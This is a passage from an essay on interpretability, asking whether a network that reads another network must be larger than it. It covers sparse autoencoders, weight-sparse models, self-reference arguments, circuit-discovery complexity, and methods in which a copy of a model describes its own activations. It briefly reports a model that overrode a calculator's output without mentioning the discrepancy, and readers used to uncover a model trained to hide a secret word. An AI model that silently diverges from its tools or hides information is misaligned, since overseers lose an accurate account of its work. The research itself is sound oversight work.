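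*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose one feature represents words starting with "s" and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the loss penalises activity, so training can reduce the penalty by adding the "starts with s" direction to the feature for "short" and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. The autoencoder still reconstructs h well, but anyone using the general feature to find words that start with "s" will miss "short", and the exception won't appear in the feature's label.

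Widening the autoencoder doesn't remove the cause of absorption and may make it more common, since a wider dictionary has room for more specific features. Changing the training method may help more. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports using a *Matryoshka* loss, which had reduced absorption in earlier work. This loss trains a series of nested dictionaries, so that the first entries have to reconstruct h reasonably well without the later, more specific ones.

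The dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same autoencoder on the same data with a different seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary considerably. Broad groups of related features are more stable than individual features. This is a problem for the idea of a single hidden network T\* that a reader has to contain, because two autoencoders can reconstruct the same target about equally well with different features. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

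Finally, an autoencoder can only list directions, so it cannot represent a curved feature, such as the circle of hours, as a single item. McDougall and colleagues describe the search for the "dark matter" of truly non-linear features as an open problem, so nobody knows how much of a model autoencoders miss for this reason. Operations are similarly difficult to represent. A model that adds numbers may rotate a vector by an amount that depends on the number, and a transcoder would have to describe that rotation with many features, each covering a small range of cases. Barez and colleagues describe an alternative that replaces an MLP layer with a sparse mixture of linear transformations, so that a single unit can represent an operation such as "add 3".

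Giving the autoencoder more weights would reduce some of these problems, especially reconstruction error and the failure to find rare features. The features it finds would still depend on the random seed, and a feature that lies along a curve would still not be a single direction.

### Training networks with less superposition

Researchers could instead train the target to use less superposition. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt that changed the activation function so that strongly active neurons suppressed weaker ones. More neurons then responded to only one concept each. But some of the superposition had moved to the suppressed neurons, where it was harder to see. These neurons still carried mixtures of features at low strength, which a later normalisation step could amplify again.

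Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set most of the weights throughout the network to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table, and they kept fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a feature over many dimensions. In the terms of the original argument, they tried to train the large sparse network T\* directly, without packing it into a smaller dense one.

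They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction loss.

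One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four central components and the rest of the network.

Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the average should become too small to register in a long list. When they tested longer lists, the model did fail to close them correctly. Dense models of similar ability failed on the same inputs.

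These circuits cover a few simple tasks, and a person needed about a day to interpret each one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested a broader sample. They set one nonzero MLP weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half of the tokens failed automatically.

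Of the nonzero weights sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues, 15% had a short description that reliably passed repeated tests on new text. In a second sparse model the figure was 9.6%, against 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training thus made individual weights much easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still had no short description that passed, and many of those have almost no measurable effect. About a quarter of the weights that mattered most to the sparse models' predictions had a description that passed.

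Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with an encoder and decoder at each stage to translate between their activations. The sparse model could serve as an interpretable replacement for the dense one. This brings back a separate reader, but this reader carries out the whole computation rather than only describing its states.

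Sparse training makes models less capable for their size. When Gao and colleagues held the total number of parameters fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the models predicted text less well. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights led to smaller circuits and better predictions, because there were more possible places for those weights. However, they have not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion. They describe sparse models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

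## Whether a reader must be larger than what it reads

The sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B can have more weights than the model because researchers chose to make them wide. The regress depends on a stronger claim, that any reader must be larger than its target, whatever its design. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for much the same claim about the human brain in *The Sensory Order* (1952), seven decades before the LessWrong comment.

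### Hayek's counting argument

Hayek regarded the brain as an apparatus that classifies events by responding to them differently, and that explains complicated things by building models out of these classes. He measured the complexity of an object by the number of classes it belongs to, and the complexity of an apparatus by the number of classes it can respond to differently.

If an object can have or lack each of ten properties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and an apparatus needs 1,024 different responses to distinguish them all. Hayek concluded that "no explaining agent can ever explain objects of its own kind", and that the brain can never fully explain its own operations. A more complex brain might explain ours, but explaining that brain would require a still more complex one.

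The counting is correct, but the two numbers measure different things. A panel of ten lamps, each either on or off, has ten properties as an object. If a second panel of the same make is wired to copy the first, it responds differently to each of the 1,024 patterns, so its complexity as an apparatus is 1,024, although the two panels are identical. A reader needs at least as many possible responses as the target has states to tell apart, but it can have that many without having more parts than the target.

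Hayek added that a model must also represent how each element would behave in other situations. In a neural network, the weights determine that behavior, so a reader that copies the activations would also need access to the weights. This makes the reader's task larger, but it does not mean the reader must contain all the weights at once.

One of Hayek's examples shows the difference. A calculating machine that can display numbers up to 999,999,999 cannot display the number of calculations it can perform. It can perform 250,000,000,000,000,000 additions of two different whole numbers whose sum fits the display, and that number alone has eighteen digits. The size of the display limits what the machine can show at one time, but an operator could have it display the first nine digits, write them down, and then have it display the other nine.

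Hayek also gave a reason for the coverage premise, which the LessWrong comment left unsupported. In his theory, a mental event's character depends entirely on its relations to all other mental events, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining them all. Similarly, a feature's full effect in a network depends on every later weight that reads its direction. But a partial explanation can still be useful. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for nested lists involved only a few components, yet it let them predict when the model would make a mistake.

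Hayek's conclusion was narrower than the regress in two ways. He thought people could understand the general principle on which the brain works, much as someone can understand clocks without knowing where the hands of a particular clock will be. He also accepted that people who knew the principle might build a machine that predicts what a brain will do. The impossibility applied only when the brain itself had to do the explaining.

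### Holding the whole description at once

The strictest reading of the containment premise would require a reader to memorise the target's weights in its own weights. The 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, at 16 bits each, take up 128 billion bits. A second network of the same size would need all 128 billion bits of its own weights to store an arbitrary file of that length, leaving none to encode how to read the file.

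Trained networks can memorise much less than this. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the model's predictions to encode the data. As they added data, this number rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million weights. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight.

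Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured a different kind of memory. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how much information the models stored in a form they could use to answer questions. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

At these rates, a model with 8 billion weights can hold between 16 and 29 billion bits. The table compares this with the size of the model's weight file at different precisions.

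| Bits per weight in the file | Length of the file | Share that fits at 2 bits per weight | Share that fits at 3.6 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 billion bits | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 8 | 64 billion bits | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 32 billion bits | 50% | 90% |

Rounding the target's weights to 4 bits nearly closes the gap at the higher rate, but only the target can be rounded this way. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a model to 8 bits did not reduce what it had stored, but rounding to 4 bits reduced its capacity from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. A reader rounded to 4 bits would so have room for only 5.6 billion bits. The rounded target may also have lost some of the knowledge the reader was supposed to find. Higher precision makes the comparison worse, since Morris and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 bits doubled the file's length but raised the average capacity only from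 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

These figures are rough. The largest model whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured had less than a thousandth as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method and found only about 0.8 bits per weight in small transformers that had to memorise random labels. Trained weights are also not random, so a more efficient code might describe them in less space.

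The calculation suggests that a network trained in the usual way is very unlikely to be able to recall all of its own full-precision weights from memory. It does not rule out the network memorising a few layers or reading the weights from a file.

### Reading the description piece by piece

A reader that can open the file does not have to be large. The mathematician Alan Turing showed this in 1936 with a machine that has a short, fixed list of rules and an unlimited paper tape. The machine is *universal*, which means that it can carry out the work of any other machine whose description is on the tape, including machines with far longer lists of rules. It works in a loop:

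1. Look up the target's current state and the symbol that the target is reading, both of which are on the tape.
2. Search the target's description for the rule that applies to this state and symbol.
3. Write down the new symbol and the new state, and mark the target's new position.
4. Go back to the first step.

The universal machine handles one symbol on the tape at a time. A longer description takes longer to search, and the record of the target's work takes up more tape, but the universal machine needs no extra rules.

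The same method works for a neural network. To compute the output of a neuron with 4,096 inputs, a program needs 4,096 weights and 4,096 activations. It multiplies each weight by its activation, adds the products, writes the result to disk, and loads the weights of the next neuron. A program with working memory for about 8,200 numbers could run most of Llama-3.1-8B this way, splitting any longer sums into smaller ones. It would have to load 16 gigabytes of weights for every token, which takes 16 seconds from a disk that supplies one gigabyte per second.

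Running a network falls far short of interpreting it. The program can compute the target's output for any input, but it can't explain that output in words. A language model that reads the weights might supply the explanation, and it could also work in stages. Written as text, with at least one token per weight, the file is at least 8 billion tokens long. A model that takes in a million tokens at a time would have to read at least 8,000 passages. That is a modest amount for a computer to read, since Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

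The reader has to process far more text if it must compare distant parts of the file. To see every pair of weights together at least once, it could split the file into 16,000 pieces of half a million tokens each and read every possible pair of pieces. The 128 million pairs would total 128 trillion tokens, more than eight times the amount of text the model was trained on. A reader that takes good notes can avoid most of these comparisons, especially as the architecture already determines which weights act on the same activations. But it has to decide what is worth noting before it knows what the other parts do, and unlike Turing's machine, it may misread a passage.

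If the disk and the notes count as part of the reader, it is larger than its target, but the regress does not follow. Interpreting this reader in turn means studying the same weights, a short program and some notes. The same small program could do this, given more disk space and time.

### Describing oneself without a regress

A description that has to cover everything, including itself, still poses a puzzle. Hayek argued at the end of his book that a complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that second picture, and so on without end. A weight file that contained a full copy of itself along with anything else would have the same problem.

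The way out is to compute part of the description when it is needed. The following instruction does this:

> Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Someone following the instruction writes the quoted words twice, first without quotation marks and then with them. These copies are the first and second halves of the instruction, so together they reproduce it word for word. A program that prints its own text in this way is called a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

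The quoted half of the instruction describes the unquoted half. The instruction doesn't describe the quoted half, because anyone who has the words can produce it by adding quotation marks. The instruction is therefore only about twice as long as the words it quotes.

The *recursion theorem*, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, extends this to every kind of computation. If a program can compute something from the text of any other program, some program can compute the same thing from its own text. For example, suppose we want a program that counts its own additions. We can write it in two parts, A and B. Part B contains a procedure that counts the additions in any program, and part A contains the text of B in quotation marks. When the program runs, B reads its own text in A, adds quotation marks to get the text of A, and joins the two to get the text of the whole program. It then counts all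 the additions in that text, including those in the counting procedure.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that builds a copy of itself. It has a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that can duplicate any description, and a controller. It also carries a description, which covers these three parts but not the description itself. The controller first has the constructor follow the description to build three new parts. It then has the copier duplicate the description, and attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The machine thus uses the description once as instructions and once as data to copy, and living cells use DNA in both ways.

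These constructions show that a finite system can have a complete description of itself, but not that every system has one. A trained language model probably cannot recite its weights from memory, although researchers have built networks that output their own weights. An agent with access to its weight file does not need a quine, because the file is already on the disk. In either case the description still has to be interpreted, since a quine prints its whole text without any account of what the text means.

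### Predicting one's own answer

A reader with a complete description of itself still cannot answer every question about itself. Suppose someone asks a model "Will your answer to this question be no?" and accepts only yes or no. If the model answers yes, it falsely predicts that it will answer no. If it answers no, it falsely denies that it will. A larger model would do no better, because neither permitted answer is correct.

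The general argument shows how to build, for any predictor, a program that it gets wrong. Let P be a predictor that takes the text of any program and predicts whether the program will answer yes or no. Let D be a program that obtains its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows, runs P on it, and gives the opposite answer to the one P predicts. P is therefore wrong about D. A different predictor might be right about D, but the same method would produce another program that it gets wrong.

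This *diagonal argument* rules out a predictor that is right about every program, including programs that consult it. It therefore rules out a reader that correctly predicts all of its own answers, if the reader can base some of those answers on its predictions. It does not rule out correct predictions of answers that do not depend on the prediction. For example, an experimenter can run a network and then ask a frozen copy what the first run answered. The copy can find the correct answer by processing the same input again, provided that it also has any random numbers the first run used.

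D can do the opposite of what P predicts only after P finishes, so D takes longer than P. The argument therefore does not apply to a predictor that takes longer than every program it has to predict. If "larger" means "slower", this is a case in which a reader for all programs of a certain kind must be larger than its targets. For a single network and a single input, though, one more run of the same length is enough.

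In a 1950 article on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics, the philosopher Karl Popper considered a machine that must predict its own future from full information about its present state. Receiving the information changes the machine's state, so the information becomes outdated, and correcting it changes the state again. Popper concluded that no such machine could predict all of its own future states, even if it obeyed the laws of classical mechanics. This problem does not arise for a quine, because the text it describes stays the same while the program runs. A network's weights and a recording of its activations also stay the same. Popper's argument does apply to a running network that must give a complete and current account of its activations, including those it uses to produce the account.

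Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, acknowledged that others had reached similar conclusions about prediction but considered their arguments too informal. He defined an inference device by its setup and its yes-or-no conclusion. A device can infer a quantity if, for every possible value of the quantity, some setup guarantees that the device correctly concludes whether the quantity has that value. The definition covers computers that predict, instruments that observe and records of the past.

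No device can infer its own conclusion. It would need a set-up in which it correctly answers whether its conclusion is no, but both yes and no would be wrong. Wolpert showed how to turn this into a question about the outside world. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe will display yes or no at noon. The states of the universe at noon in which it displays yes will turn into some set of states by one o'clock. The computer is asked to display at noon whether the universe will be outside that set at one o'clock. The universe will be outside the set exactly when the display shows no, so the displayed answer is always wrong, even if the computer has unlimited computing power and its programmer has included the correct answer in the program.

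Another device may be able to answer the question that the first one cannot. Wolpert proved that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. However, two devices that can be set up independently cannot both infer each other's conclusions. He also defined a stronger relation, in which one device can predict what another would conclude however the other is set up. No two devices can predict each other in this sense. If one device predicts a second in this sense and the second predicts a third, the first also predicts the third. A chain of such devices therefore can never lead back to its starting point.

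Part of the regress therefore remains, because a guarantee of this kind for each reader requires another reader. But the proofs do not involve size, so the next reader need not have more parts than the last. Wolpert's results also concern only guarantees, so a device may still be right about itself nearly always, and two networks may still predict each other well enough to be useful.

### Programs that may never stop

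Another result seems to be a problem for every reader, whatever it reads. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs the word "yes". No procedure can decide such a property correctly for all programs, unless all programs have it or none do.

The proof relies on programs that may run forever. Suppose a procedure could always decide whether a program ever outputs "yes". Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M, discards its output, and then outputs "yes". The new program outputs "yes" exactly when M finishes. The procedure could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, but Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this.

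A single forward pass of a transformer always finishes, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer performs a number of multiplications that depends only on the length of the input. The number of possible inputs up to a given length is also finite, so in principle one could decide whether any of them makes the network output "yes" by trying them all. This is infeasible in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different inputs of ten tokens. But the question is still decidable, and there may be a faster method than trying every input.

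Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a model works as an agent with no limit on its running time or on the notes it can keep, because the agent as a whole can then behave like any program. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every such agent, so someone may still be able to prove that one particular agent never does a particular thing.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

For networks that always finish running, the practical limit is search time. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how the time needed to find a circuit grows with the size of an MLP, which can be a whole network or part of a transformer.

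One of their problems is to find a *sufficient circuit*, a set of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. The whole network is always sufficient, so the question is whether a small set is enough. A thousand neurons contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Any one set is easy to check by removing the other neurons and running the network, but there are far too many to check them all.

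Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete* for a single given input. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of the thousands known, but nobody has found one, and most researchers believe that none exists. Limiting the depth of the network or the size of the circuit does not remove the difficulty in general. Settling for a circuit that is close to the smallest does not help either, under any definition of "close" that Adolfi and colleagues considered. They obtained similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and for finding neurons that make the network give a chosen output when an experimenter copies in their activations from another run.

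The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because just checking a proposed circuit may require an enormous search. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some published circuits match a model on the test data but fail on other inputs.

Being larger helps a reader little with this kind of difficulty. If a reader tries every subset of the neurons, each additional neuron doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more neurons in the same time. The same limit applies to a network that reads itself, a network that reads a smaller one, and a human researcher with a computer.

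Some useful questions are much easier. One can find neurons that are active on every example of a concept and inactive on every counterexample by running all the examples and checking each neuron. To find a sufficient circuit together with one neuron that it cannot do without, one can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the change are sufficient, and the last one removed is essential to them. This takes at most one run per neuron. The circuit may include many neurons that contribute nothing, so it is less informative than the smallest circuit. An automated method by Conmy and colleagues removes one component at a time if the effect is small enough. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this method is well suited to finding such circuits.

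The hardness results are also worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every possible network, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, but the search may still be fast on a particular trained network. Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Programs for solving logical puzzles can sometimes handle very large ones, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that one can translate the search for a small circuit on a single input into such a puzzle.

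They chose to study the worst case because researchers know so little about the structure of trained networks. They accept that this structure might make circuits easier to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often produce circuits that are unfaithful or unnecessarily large. That evidence shows the limits of current methods, but it doesn't settle whether a better method could use regularities in trained networks that the networks in the proofs lack.

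## Using a copy of the network to describe its activations

None of these limits prevents a network from describing part of the state of another network its own size. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by recording an activation vector inside a target network, feeding it to a copy of that network, and prompting the copy to explain what the vector means. Before that, the best-known automated reader was much larger than its target.

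### GPT-4 as a reader of GPT-2

In the OpenAI study of 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, but it is generally believed to be far larger. The procedure had three steps:

1. *Explain.* GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation written next to each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
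2. *Simulate.* In a separate run, GPT-4 receives only the explanation and a passage, and estimates how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. *Score.* The score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations.

GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 of GPT-2 XL's MLP neurons. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or higher, and most scored poorly. Many of the neurons are polysemantic, and a larger reader cannot make them easy to describe in one phrase. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), citing the same study, warns that a label may fail when the data change, so even a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold for other data.

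GPT-4 worked from outside GPT-2, comparing passages with numbers. It could have done little with GPT-2's raw activation vectors, because nothing in its training connects directions in GPT-2's activation space with meanings. But a copy of GPT-2 has the layers that were trained to use those directions.

### Inserting a vector in place of a word

A vector from the middle of the residual stream has as many entries as the vector a word starts with, and the network seems to use many of the same directions in both places. This makes the following experiment possible:

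1. Run the target on a text and save the residual stream vector at one token and one layer.
2. Give a copy of the target a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The meaning of the word 'X' is".
3. When the copy reaches the placeholder, replace the vector there with the saved one, either at the start of the network or a few layers in.
4. Let the copy continue the text.

If the saved vector represents France, the copy might continue with "a country in western Europe".

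Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, work this way without any training. Barez and colleagues give an example Patchscopes prompt, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the saved vector replaces the question mark. The pattern leads the copy to repeat the last item, so the copy names what the vector represents.

The copy never received such a vector at the start of a word during training, so it may misinterpret the vector or lose some of its content. The result also depends on the vector's length. When Belinda Li and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline, they inserted each vector at five different lengths and counted only the best of the five descriptions. Patchscopes tests are more generous. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual test inserts the vector into each layer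 of the copy in turn and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have to choose among about 32 outputs.

### Training the copy to read

*LatentQA* trains the copy on questions and answers about activations. A language model writes a prompt (for example, an instruction to evoke triumphant hubris in the next reply), a question about how the assistant will respond, and the correct answer. The researchers run the target on the prompt and save its activations, then fine-tune the copy to answer the question from those activations alone. In tests by Millicent Li and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reader trained this way answered 64% of factual questions correctly, compared with 38% for Patchscopes.

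If the training examples are too few or too similar, the copy may memorise which answers go with which vectors without learning to read new ones. Activation Oracles, introduced in the first section, use more varied training data so that they can answer almost any question about an activation. They were used successfully on a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a word secret. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as listing the concepts active just before the model replied and picking out any that had not appeared in the conversation.

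Both methods need correct answers for training, and for most activations nobody knows the correct description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a *natural language autoencoder*, which works like a sparse autoencoder but uses a short English text instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the target. The *verbaliser* turns the activation vector into a description, and the *reconstructor* turns the description back into a vector. The verbaliser's prompt, reproduced in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is an instruction to act as an AI researcher and describe the inserted vector in two or three snippets of text.

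Training was unstable when both networks began as exact copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had the language model Claude summarise the text that preceded each vector, and first fine-tuned both networks on the pairs of vectors and summaries. The two networks then trained together without any reference descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats this procedure on the language model Qwen3-8B, with vectors from layer 24. For each vector, the verbaliser writes eight descriptions, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from each one. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small squared error.

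Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to investigate odd behaviour. In one case, a model replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The descriptions suggested faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In another case, a model ignored a calculator's wrong output and gave the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy, because it had already computed the answer.

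Karvonen and colleagues examined the four published cases and found that Claude Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The explanations may still be right, but these cases do not show that finding them required the activations.

The reward may also favour descriptions of what the target read over descriptions of what it worked out from the text. The target computed the vector from the text before it, so a good paraphrase of that text may be enough to rebuild the vector.

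### Does a larger reader describe more?

Belinda Li and colleagues compared readers of different sizes on the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five models, including the target itself, to write the public labels of features from the wide Llama Scope autoencoders. For each feature, the model received the feature's direction in place of a word.

Two of the readers, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, have different activation spaces from the target. The researchers added a linear map to translate the target's vectors for each of these readers, and trained the map along with the reader. They also trained a second version of the 70B reader whose map had already been trained to convert the target's activations into the 70B model's activations on the same text.

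The first test used 1,550 features left out of training. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged how well each description matched the feature's label. The other two tests used vectors unlike any in training. One used complete residual stream vectors, which combine many features. The other used differences between the vectors for two similar sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. These vectors had no labels, so the researchers scored the descriptions with a method similar to that of Bills and colleagues. A model used each description to predict how closely the activation at each token would align with the vector.

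The table gives all scores out of 100. For the last two columns, 100 would mean a perfect correlation.

| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B | New features, judged against labels | Complete activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself), trained | 76 | 50 | 32 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77 | 49 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 77 | 47 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70 | 21 | 12 |
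| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, map starting at random | 64 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, map prepared in advance | 74 | 34 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (SelfIE) | 40 | 43 | 21 |

The 70B model is nearly nine times the size of the target, but neither version described the target as well as the trained 8B copy. On complete activations, both versions did worse than the untrained copy. The best of five attempts by the untrained copy scored 43, and training raised this by only about seven points. Most of the ability to read such vectors was therefore already in the target's own weights.

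This does not prove that larger readers are worse in general. The researchers trained the 70B model with LoRA, which adjusts a relatively small number of added weights. LoRA alone cannot explain the gap, since the 8B copy did as well with it as with full training. But preparing the map raised the 70B model's score on complete activations from 13 to 34, and a better map might raise it further. The 70B model's extra size did not make up for the map's imperfect translation of the target's directions.

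So a reader doesn't have to be larger than its target to describe a single vector. But the descriptions are far from complete. A score of 50 is a correlation of 0.5, which means the predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in the true values.

### Similar activations or self-knowledge

Belinda Li and colleagues call this advantage *privileged access*, meaning that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, did as well as the target itself. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 on new features, higher than Gemma-2-9B itself (43) and Llama-3.1-8B (34).

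The scores follow how similar the reader's activations are to the target's more closely than whether the two are the same network. For each feature, the researchers correlated its activity in the target with the activity along the same direction in the reader, on the same text. The average correlation was 0.94 for Llama-3-8B, 0.89 for the instruction-tuned version, 0.54 for the 70B model with the prepared map, and almost zero for Qwen3-8B.

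Qwen3-8B nonetheless scored 70 on new features, so an unrelated model can learn what many of the target's directions mean if it has enough labelled examples. This training helped Qwen much less with complete activations, which it had not seen in training. Millicent Li and colleagues found an even larger drop when they trained Ministral-8B, a model from a different company, to answer questions about Llama's activations. It answered about 8% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for a copy of Llama.

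These results suggest that the copy needs no special ability to examine itself, since its later layers respond to the France direction just as the target's do. A similar design isn't enough, since Qwen3-8B has the same residual stream width and number of attention heads as the target. The reader must also use the same directions for the same features. Networks trained from different random weights usually don't, so the close match between the two Llama versions probably reflects some shared training.

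Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and also requires that a network represent facts about its own states, such as that it arrived at an answer by guessing. Using its hidden states is not enough, because a network does that in every task. For example, a model uses them to classify the sentiment of a film review, which nobody regards as introspection. By this standard, the feature tests do not show introspection, but a copy's description of a recorded vector can still be correct and useful.

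### Where the training labels came from

The 8B reader learned from features in the wide Llama Scope autoencoders, which together are about four times the size of the target. A defender of the containment premise could argue that a reader larger than the target is still necessary, but only during training.

The untrained copy is the best evidence against this. It used no autoencoder or labels, yet it described complete activations better than the 70B readers did. Natural language autoencoders don't use a dictionary of features either, although they need a second copy of the target and some summaries from Claude.

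The trained copy also reached between 71% and 89% of its final score, depending on the test, with only 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the dictionary. Belinda Li and colleagues compared it with a simple baseline that finds the most similar direction in the training data and copies its label. On three of the four measures, the copy with 0.8% of the data did better than the baseline with all of it. With the same 0.8%, Qwen3-8B reached only 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower than the copy's. But finding those 1,024 features still required training an autoencoder, and the experiment doesn't show whether features from a much narrower autoencoder would have worked as well.

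The trained reader sometimes described features more accurately than their labels did. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its public label describes technical terms related to computation. The reader correctly described it as responding to phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. The researchers checked 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and attributed about 44 of the failures to vague or wrong labels and another 11 to the judge. In the simulation test, the reader's descriptions of new features scored 45, slightly higher than the labels' 43.

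### Predicting the effect of a change

A description of a vector leaves out what the vector does, so Belinda Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of *activation patching*. In this technique, an experimenter replaces some of a network's activations with activations from another run.

For example, the target's input is "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. The experimenter runs the target on the same text with "Rome" in place of "Paris", records the activations at one token, and inserts them at the same token in a block of the target's layers when it runs on the original text. The reader receives the original text, the position and the inserted activations, and must predict whether the target's answer changes and what it will be.

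When Qwen3-8B was the target, a trained copy of it predicted 64% of the outcomes exactly. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same outcomes, predicted 54%, and an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted only 5%. When Llama was the target, its trained copy again did better, predicting 49% compared with Qwen's 42%.

The researchers then trained copies that received the text and the position but not the vector. These copies still predicted 60% of the outcomes for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Llama, in both cases more than the other model predicted with the vector. Most of the copy's advantage therefore didn't come from reading the inserted activations. The copy may respond to the text as the target does, and so guess better which changes would alter the answer.

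In another test, which used no inserted vector, the target answered a multiple-choice question that included a hint such as "The answer is B". The reader saw the question and the hint, and had to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

| Target | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained on the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 57% |

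An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B was right only 9% of the time. It rarely predicted any change, although removing the hint changed the answer in roughly half of the cases. Training clearly helped, but the copy also had an easier task than Llama. If the copy can learn to disregard the hint, it can answer the question itself, and its answer will often match the target's because it started from the same weights. Llama would answer many of the questions differently. Singh and colleagues make a related point about an earlier study, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. A model could do this by simulating its own run, without needing to represent its own states.

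### Reading the activations or recovering the text

Millicent Li and colleagues asked whether earlier tests of trained readers had required any access to activations. In a question about a country's currency, for example, the target read a text that mentioned the United States, and the reader was supposed to use the target's activations to answer "dollar".

The researchers gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original text and the question, with no activations. It answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as the reader trained with LatentQA. With Ministral, the copy that saw only the text scored 68%, compared with 61% for the trained reader. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a reader gets any information from the activations beyond what the text contained.

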